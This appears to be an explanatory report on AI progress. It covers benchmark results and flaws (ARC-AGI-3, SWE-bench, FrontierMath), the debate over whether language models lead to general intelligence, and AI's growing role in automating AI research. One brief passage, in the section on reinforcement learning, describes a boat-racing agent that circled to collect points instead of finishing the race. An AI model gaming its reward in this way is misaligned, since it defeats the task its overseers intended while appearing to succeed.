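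GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both earlier versions of ARC-AGI but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this failure was due to lost memory, because the harness erased the model's reasoning after each move. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that its skill with grids was narrow.

### Altered problems and faulty tests

Researchers can also test for stored patterns by slightly changing familiar problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They also tested adding irrelevant remarks, which lowered scores by up to 65%. For example, a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five.

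Part of the variation between versions is chance. If a model gets 85% of such problems right, its score will typically vary by 3 or 4 points between sets of 100 questions. But chance doesn't explain why models subtracted the small kiwis, which is a failure to understand the question.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that were made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs but failed completely beyond a certain number.

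The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. A model that understands the method but gets one move in 1,000 wrong, on average, would complete the 10-disc puzzle only 36% of the time and almost never complete the 15-disc one. In a published reply, Alex Lawsen added that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. So the study showed that those models were unreliable over long sequences, which matters in practice, but it was poor evidence that they couldn't reason.

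Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Long lists of moves are also less of an obstacle for a system like Astra, which can write a program to produce them. Opus 5's result on Witness suggests that unfamiliar combinations may remain difficult for longer.

Flawed benchmarks can make models look more or less capable than they are. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 software-repair problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

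The two faults push scores in opposite directions. A model that wrote a correct repair for every problem could still fail those 82 and score about 84%. A model that had memorized the original repairs could pass them, because its answers would match what the tests require. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

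### Unsolved mathematics

Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether models do more than retrieve stored solutions, because they have no known solutions to retrieve. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems run by Epoch AI, comes close to such a test because its problems are newly written and mostly private. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% when that level launched in July 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on it.

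The two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems. That correction can't account for most of the rise, but it shows that small differences in the older scores were unreliable. Small differences in newer scores can be unreliable too. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page listed a rival model, Fable 5.1, with a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%.

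FrontierMath problems have known answers. On a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Astra solved only 2 (3%) within a fixed budget. This shows that a system can score nearly perfectly on problems written for a test and still solve few open research problems. It doesn't show how far Astra falls short of mathematicians, because no person has solved the other 66 either and nobody knows how hard they are.

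On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about a function closely linked to the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The communities confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs accepted the proof. No person could check it by reading it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

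Claude could not have copied this proof from its training data, but it is harder to establish how much of the discovery was Claude's. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. OpenAI's claim in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, raises a similar question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said OpenAI took the same route he and Alpöge had taken.

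These are new problems in a field that the models' training data covers very well. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models succeed where two conditions hold: pretraining has covered the subject, and answers can be checked exactly during training. Mathematics meets both, so even a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be compatible with the argument. The paper goes too far when it adds that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject, since a doctor reasons better about an illness than a lawyer does. Still, people with no training in ARC's games can usually make some progress in them.

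### Ability, practice or search

The harness can't explain most of the difference between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. With the same two features, Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private games, which are harder. OpenAI ran the first test and ARC Prize the second, so the set-ups may differ in other ways, but the 60-point gap is too large for those differences to explain. The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes two harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

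OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what their models trained on, which makes it much harder to tell general ability from practice. They could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with artificial games and one without, and testing both on a different kind of game. If the copy trained without the games did nearly as well, the gains would have to come from something broader than practice.

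Outsiders can write a new test, keep its format secret, and run it on models that were already finished. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this in March 2026. Its private games were new, but developers had been able to study three public preview games since July 2025. Models at the time scored almost nothing, but the harness used to run them discarded their reasoning. Rerunning those models with their developers' memory features would show how much of that failure came from losing their earlier reasoning. It would be useful to compare Astra's score with its results on games whose format its developers had never seen. If it learned those games as quickly as people do, practice on ARC-like games would be a poor explanation of its score.

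Tasks without clear rules or exact answers would be a harder test. ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI", partly because its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games but says the main unknown is how robust that skill is. He expects Astra to do best where a machine can check the answers. If the gains came from general ability, models should also improve on open-ended work that cannot be scored automatically, but that work should lag if the gains came from practice alone.

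## Are language models a route to general intelligence?

People who accept every score ARC Prize has published can still disagree about where language models are heading. Some think the models already have general intelligence, some think another approach has to replace them, and some think generality is the wrong goal. Part of the dispute is about definitions, but several arguments rest on premises that experiments can test.

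### The claim that it is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, made the boldest claim. In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they answered yes. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They compare machines with an individual person, who makes mistakes and knows only a few subjects well, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect, know everything or work like a brain. They add that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

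Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson's article for their university. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. Other researchers at the university found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which almost no one achieves. Chen and colleagues argue that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would mean almost no human has general intelligence.

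Philosophers responded in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on Daily Nous, a news site for their profession. Martin Peterson found the argument fairly convincing. Daniel Story found it inconsistent because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric when critics require tasks that need a body. Chen and colleagues point to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. Another commenter, Will Conner, replied that Hawking had a body and chose his own goals. The claim can survive Story's objection if "cognitive tasks" excludes physical ones. It then covers only work that someone could do through a keyboard, so robots' trouble with unfamiliar objects isn't evidence against it.

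Chen and colleagues compare language models to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. Conner thinks this comparison assumes that general intelligence doesn't require forming new goals in new situations, when it may. The ARC-AGI-3 games test part of this ability, because a model has to work out the aim of a game without being told. Somebody else still decides that the model should play.

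Chen and colleagues have a weaker answer to critics' objection that children learn from few examples while models need enormous amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but someone choosing which of them to teach a new game would pick the faster learner. The reply works if general intelligence means skill at a fixed range of tasks, but not if it means efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it.

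They also say that a system has a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances, a standard that has the advantage of being testable. By that standard, the transformer trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan had a poor model of the city, because a few detours were enough to make it fail. But that network was small, so its failure is little evidence about a system like Astra.

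Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. He said that a large enough lookup table could reply correctly to anything typed into it, yet nobody would call it intelligent. In his view, we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they have brains like ours, so considering how a computer produces its answers isn't bias. He compared this to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough unless you know that people have been making convincing fakes.

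Maudlin is right that a system's origin is evidence. But his table has an entry for every possible input, so it never fails, whereas the one Chollet described fails when a situation is unlike those it has stored. Maudlin's objection is therefore about whether to call such a system intelligent, and someone forecasting its abilities can leave that question open. His table is also too large to build, as he accepts, and Othello-GPT showed that a trained network can work out a board position instead of looking it up.

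Marcus and two colleagues published a short reply in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the claim that AGI has arrived confuses benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. A blog post, *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), lists Capraro's objections: the original idea of general intelligence required robustness and reliability, doing well on benchmarks differs from handling novelty, and quite different processes can produce the same output. Evidence can settle only the objection about novelty, and so far it is mixed. Astra needed fewer moves than most people in games that were new to it, while Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game with an unfamiliar combination of rules.

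More benchmark scores probably won't settle this argument. Krakauer recalls that researchers had already claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 (2023), and Chollet had objected even earlier that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence. Models have improved enormously since then, but people are still making the same points. Another blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), observes that Chen and colleagues also slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The change matters because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a model could meet Chen and colleagues' standard without coming close to doing that.

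### LeCun's case for a different base

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for general intelligence. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to build an alternative, so he has a financial interest in being right.

Yann LeCun argues that a language model can give every possible next token a probability because text consists of discrete symbols from a limited set. The physical world is continuous and noisy, so no system can predict every detail of what a camera will record next. He also holds that intelligent action requires predicting what each possible action would do and searching for a sequence that reaches the goal, and in his view language models do neither. When they reason in steps, they look for text that sounds like a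 good plan, without simulating what would happen if someone carried it out. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese news report on an interview with him, gives an example. Asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models answer yes because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present scene into a set of numbers that leaves out unpredictable detail. A second network uses those numbers and a proposed action to predict the numbers for the next scene. If you push an open bottle of water, for example, you can predict that it may fall over but not where each drop will go. To plan, the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions in this simplified form and picks the one that ends closest to its goal.

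LeWorldModel, a world model from March 2026, has only 15 million parameters and succeeded 96% of the time at Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into place. It planned up to about 50 times faster than existing methods. This shows that the approach works on a small control problem, but it is far from showing that the approach leads to general intelligence. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey sells world models, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2 (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

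LeCun often compares a chatbot with a small child, as he did at a Paris conference in July (Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports the talk). A language model might train on 20 trillion tokens. At about 3 bytes each, that is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

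By the age of four, a child has taken in nearly twice as much data through the eyes as the model's training text contains. But the amount of data does not explain the difference in their abilities. A model trained on 38 trillion tokens would have received about as much data as the child, and few people expect the extra text to teach it to clear a table.

The bytes aren't equally informative either. A child sees nearly the same thing from one second to the next. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, and at that rate the 60 terabytes of text would shrink to 5. The visual stream would have to shrink 23-fold to reach the same size. That seems possible for hours spent looking at the same few rooms, although the retina has already removed some of the repetition. LeCun can fairly reply that repetition is useful, because a learner can only predict a scene that has some regularity.

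People born blind are a harder case for LeCun. They receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet they reason, plan and run households like anyone else. They can still touch, hear and move around, so their example doesn't show that text is enough. But it does suggest that acting on the world and feeling the result matters more than the amount of data. This supports LeCun's argument about planning, though it undermines his argument from data volume.

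In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he restated his case with examples from robotics. He said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training, and that fully self-driving cars don't exist although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours (The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026)). But the teenager's training also includes some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. A more serious objection is that self-driving cars don't run on chatbots. Transformer reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles and still make strange mistakes. If systems built on driving data also learn slowly, slow learning is a weakness of current machine learning in general, not of language models in particular.

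*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun concedes two exceptions, mathematics and software, to his claim that AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated. He attributes these exceptions to code and mathematics being predictable sequences, but the real reason may be that a computer can check code and proofs automatically. If LeCun's explanation is right, language models should stay weak at physical tasks however they are trained, whereas if automatic checking is the reason, they should improve at those tasks wherever a simulator is accurate enough to score their attempts.

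His other well-known argument is about accumulating errors. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, repeat it from his 2024 lectures. If each token has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Small error rates add up over a long answer, as they do over the moves of a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle. If a model makes one error per 10,000 tokens on average, a 10,000-token answer is right only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one, but reasoning models do correct themselves. If they corrected nine errors in ten, the same answer would be right 90% of the time. The calculation also applies to any other system that works step by step, including one that plans with a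 world model. Google's Genie 3, a world model that generates interactive worlds, can keep them going for only a few minutes.

LeCun predicts that by early 2027 everyone will see the need for a new approach, though he doesn't expect one to be ready by then. He would still keep language models. In the design he described in the interview, a language model handles conversation, stored knowledge, code and mathematics, a world model predicts the effects of actions, and another component keeps the system within its goals and safety limits. He therefore disagrees with the laboratories mainly about which part should do the planning.

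### Is generality the wrong aim?

Goldfeder and colleagues reject general intelligence as a goal. They argue that humans aren't general, since evolution equipped us for a narrow set of tasks and we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and whom an ordinary computer program beats easily. They add that no single method works best on every problem, and that with limited resources, a specialist will outdo a system that has to do everything. They conclude that the field should aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns.

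Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had objected to the first of these claims in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains never have enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

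That is true, but it doesn't matter much, because nearly all possible problems are meaningless. The No Free Lunch theorem, which is behind their claim about methods, averages over every possible problem. Of all the sequences of 0s and 1s that begin 0000, exactly half continue with a 0, so averaged over all of them, every method of prediction is right half the time. The sequences people care about have patterns, and many share the same ones. The theorem doesn't rule out one system being good at predicting most of the sequences people care about.

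Whether specialised systems outperform general ones is a factual question, and the answer seems to change with time. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a strong example in favour of specialisation. On ARC-AGI-2, NVIDIA's small specialised model beat far larger ones in 2025, but general-purpose models have since scored much higher. Language processing used to need a separate system for each task, and now one model handles them all. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send each input to specialised groups of parameters, so they are specialised internally. If so, specialisation is compatible with building one general system.

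Their definition also brings back the breadth they object to, because a system that can learn to beat people at *any* human task is more general than most definitions of AGI require. The new element is that they would judge a system by how quickly it learns rather than by what it can already do. This would be a useful change, and they acknowledge that it is close to Chollet's view. But they propose no set of tasks for measuring that speed, and they don't specify which tasks count as useful.

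### What might be missing

Others think language models are necessary but incomplete. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic machinery, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in ordinary programs. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a dense net that always has small holes. He thinks people keep revising a web of concepts, while a trained model can only recombine what it has stored, so it needs a symbolic system alongside it to produce truly new ideas.

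His company's main demonstration doesn't prove this. Asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, the company's hybrid system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 suggested something similar when two of Transformer's journalists gave it the same problem. Scientists had been publishing research on such lattices for decades.

The evidence for hybrids is better in mathematics, where Lean checks each step of a proof by fixed rules. But this evidence also makes the hybrid position harder to distinguish from what laboratories already do. Astra wrote its own route-finding program for a maze game, and that program is symbolic in Marcus's sense. The hybrid position is worth testing as the claim that designers have to build such programs in because models can't reliably write them when needed.

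Continual learning is the other common candidate. A person who starts a job gets better at it for months, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so all it can carry from one task to the next is notes it can reread. Notes can help a lot, as Astra's gains from better memory features on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But the games in that benchmark are short, and skills are much harder to write down than facts.

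Developers can keep training a model after release, and winning entries in the ARC competitions trained their models further on each puzzle. But learning one skill can make a model worse at another. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate mathematical solutions made it worse at following instructions, but reinforcement learning did not. This is some evidence that forgetting depends on the training method and that researchers can reduce it. Hassabis sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer.

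### Scaling and reinforcement learning

The remaining position is that language models lack nothing fundamental. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. People who hold this view usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They expect models to keep improving as they get larger, and reinforcement learning to supply the skills that pretraining doesn't. They treat poor memory or weak vision as ordinary engineering problems.

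Recent results fit this view better than its critics expected. Even with the Standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to well over half in six months. This is hard to interpret, though, because OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's design. If the model contains one of the big ideas that Hassabis had in mind, its success supports his view rather than the idea that scaling alone is enough. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs.

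The weakest premise is that reinforcement learning will work for any skill. So far it has worked best where a program can score the answer. Most jobs have no such program, and a poor substitute can teach the wrong behavior. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the system earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled to hit them repeatedly and didn't finish the race. However, training with the reward models that Yin and colleagues used improved both conversation and mathematics, even though those reward models had no access to correct answers. Similar results on longer, less well-defined tasks would be stronger evidence for the scaling position than another high score in mathematics.

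David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, also expects progress to come from computation, but he wants to train systems without human text. He has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company whose systems are meant to learn purely from experience. His precedent is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. This worked because a computer can use the rules of chess to simulate a game perfectly. Nobody can simulate a hospital that way, so his plan may depend on the kind of world model that LeCun wants to build.

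### What still counts as a language model

Several of these positions are compatible if one uses "language model" to mean a pure text predictor and another uses it to mean a whole 2026 system, with its images, reinforcement learning and tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* accepts that such a system is mechanically a next-token predictor, but warns that this doesn't fully explain what the deployed system can do. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly say that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to give a further argument.

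LeCun uses "language model" in the broad sense when he discusses data, but in the narrow sense when he discusses training. He told reporters in Seoul that language models capture knowledge from text, images and video but lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect (Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He objects to predicting tokens, so adding pictures to a language model wouldn't satisfy him.

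The distinction between language models and world models has blurred. Shen and colleagues built robot controllers from a vision-language model and trained them to predict future scenes, a method very close to JEPA. If such robots succeed, that won't settle the dispute between LeCun, who can say they needed a world model, and his opponents, who can say the world model grew out of a language model. A clearer bet would be on whether the most capable system of 2030 begins its training by predicting large amounts of text.

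### What researchers believe

Surveys have the same problem with wording. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in language processing in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the analysis included the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years. They were about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion. The sample was 73% academic and 58% American.

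Only 17% of respondents agreed that, with the computation and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, which was the largest gap in the survey. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, because people chose a range such as 0–20% and the researchers counted its midpoint. But that could explain only a few percentage points, so specialists evidently thought that enthusiasm for scaling was far more common in their field than it was.

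Yet 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were "significant steps toward the development of AGI", a term the survey deliberately left undefined. The two answers are consistent, since someone can think a method is progress without thinking it is sufficient. In the same survey, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 67% agreed if the model also had access to other data, such as images. The 51% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the sample had too many Americans, and 61% of Americans agreed compared with 31% of Europeans.

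The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about general intelligence more directly for the report of its 2025 presidential panel. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so they don't reveal a trend. The answers also depend on which techniques were "established" or "current" at the time. In 2022 these did not include training models to reason by rewarding correct answers, so a respondent who rejected scaling then could regard Astra as an example of the new ideas she had thought necessary.

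## What has skill at programming brought to AI research and cyber attack?

Programs are text, and the web contains many of them, so language models learned some programming from prediction alone. For example, the smaller Qwen model in Yin and colleagues' experiments could solve more than half of the HumanEval problems before reinforcement learning. Further training adds to this skill, because a computer can check programs automatically.

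AI research and cyber attack also depend heavily on programming. Researchers build and test language models with software, so a model that writes software can help build its successor. Attackers break into computer systems by exploiting faults in software.

### What the laboratories report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released the programming tool Claude Code. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic thinks lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

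Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has automated its research as a whole, using a scale from Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5. It used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

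OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but spending doesn't measure what the research achieved.

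Both companies reported these figures about themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them.

### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Suppose coding takes up a share p of research time and AI makes it s times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole of research speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes instant, research runs 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. If coding becomes ten times as fast, research runs 1.37 times as fast. This calculation follows Amdahl's law. If checking the model's code takes a tenth of the original working time, even instant coding makes research only 1.25 times as fast. The formula doesn't count the benefit of useful experiments that researchers may run only because coding has become faster.

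Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). By Amdahl's law, a doubling would require AI to eliminate at least half of all research time.

In November Anthropic seemed to go further. Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company had acknowledged its progress could be twice as fast as in 2024–2025. This is a second-hand account, and it compares the present with earlier years, whereas the August estimate compared research with and without AI at the same date. Progress could have doubled partly for reasons unrelated to AI's help.

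In a report on Anthropic's internal progress, METR, which measures time horizons, tried to separate these causes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the main findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of an acceleration that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. So Anthropic could have been right in both August and November.

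However, the 80% is a guess, and METR worked from unpublished data and Anthropic's private version of the capabilities index. Even so, many people revised their forecasts of when AI will automate research, as TheZvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### How agents do on research itself

METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. METR then gave six models the 78th record, a highly optimised version, and budgets of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, while METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people would have gained about 4% in speed for $10,000.

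In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on work that can't be scored by timing it. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may not be neutral judges of someone else's answer. Still, the agents failed at the work that remained after the programming was done, which is where Amdahl's law suggests the remaining delay would be.

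Some evidence suggests that models are also improving at research decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. It also cites developers' tests in which models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but seldom solved complex debugging problems.

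OpenAI's data on its own research tasks are harder to interpret. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, concludes from OpenAI's figures that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and sees no sign that progress on real research tasks was speeding up. His November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds newer data from OpenAI and Google. It finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's benchmark predict. Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's ability because their designers have to choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

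That explanation is plausible, but another would produce the same chart. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably give it harder ones as agents improve, so the success rate on four-hour tasks could stay level while the agents got better. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same set of real tasks. Naam also says little about Anthropic, because the company has released less detailed data.

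Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, expects a much faster change. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem. He argues that models can find a great many easy improvements in both fields because they are very persistent and have a superhuman capacity for the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) also starts from easy improvements but stresses that they run out, just as a robot helping with an apple harvest is very useful only until it has picked every apple within its reach. The speedrun was a hard test because volunteers had already improved on it 78 times. Agents may find much more to improve in a laboratory's private problems, which fewer people have worked on.

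### Could the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and eight other economists ask when AI's help with research would be enough to keep progress accelerating without adding people or computing hardware. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Even automating all research would not guarantee it, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 at predicting text, for example, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. In the simplest version with usable data, progress sustains its own acceleration if:

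r × e × k > 1

The first factor, r, is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort while progress is steady. The second, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, k, is the number of index points a model gains when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

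Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is 1. They estimate k at about 6.5 from the relation between training computation and the index. Doubling efficiency therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. But with r at 1, research effort must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. If the laboratory adds no people or chips, the extra 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, which takes an increase of about 15% per point. If the increase is smaller, progress slows.

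Nobody has measured e directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when studies had found no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, so the condition is not met.

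The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. METR's own survey of technical workers found 1.4 to 2 times. But r may be too low, since one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting these values into their formula gives:

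| Productivity gain over 16 index points | r × e × k if efficiency triples each year | r × e × k if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only the most generous pair of assumptions gives a result above 1, and even that result depends on research effort having only tripled each year. OpenAI says the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so effort has probably grown faster recently. Naam estimates from his own model that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which is close to the bottom of the middle column. The best reading of these numbers is therefore "not yet", but they are imprecise. In the middle column alone, the shortfall ranges from less than twofold to sevenfold.

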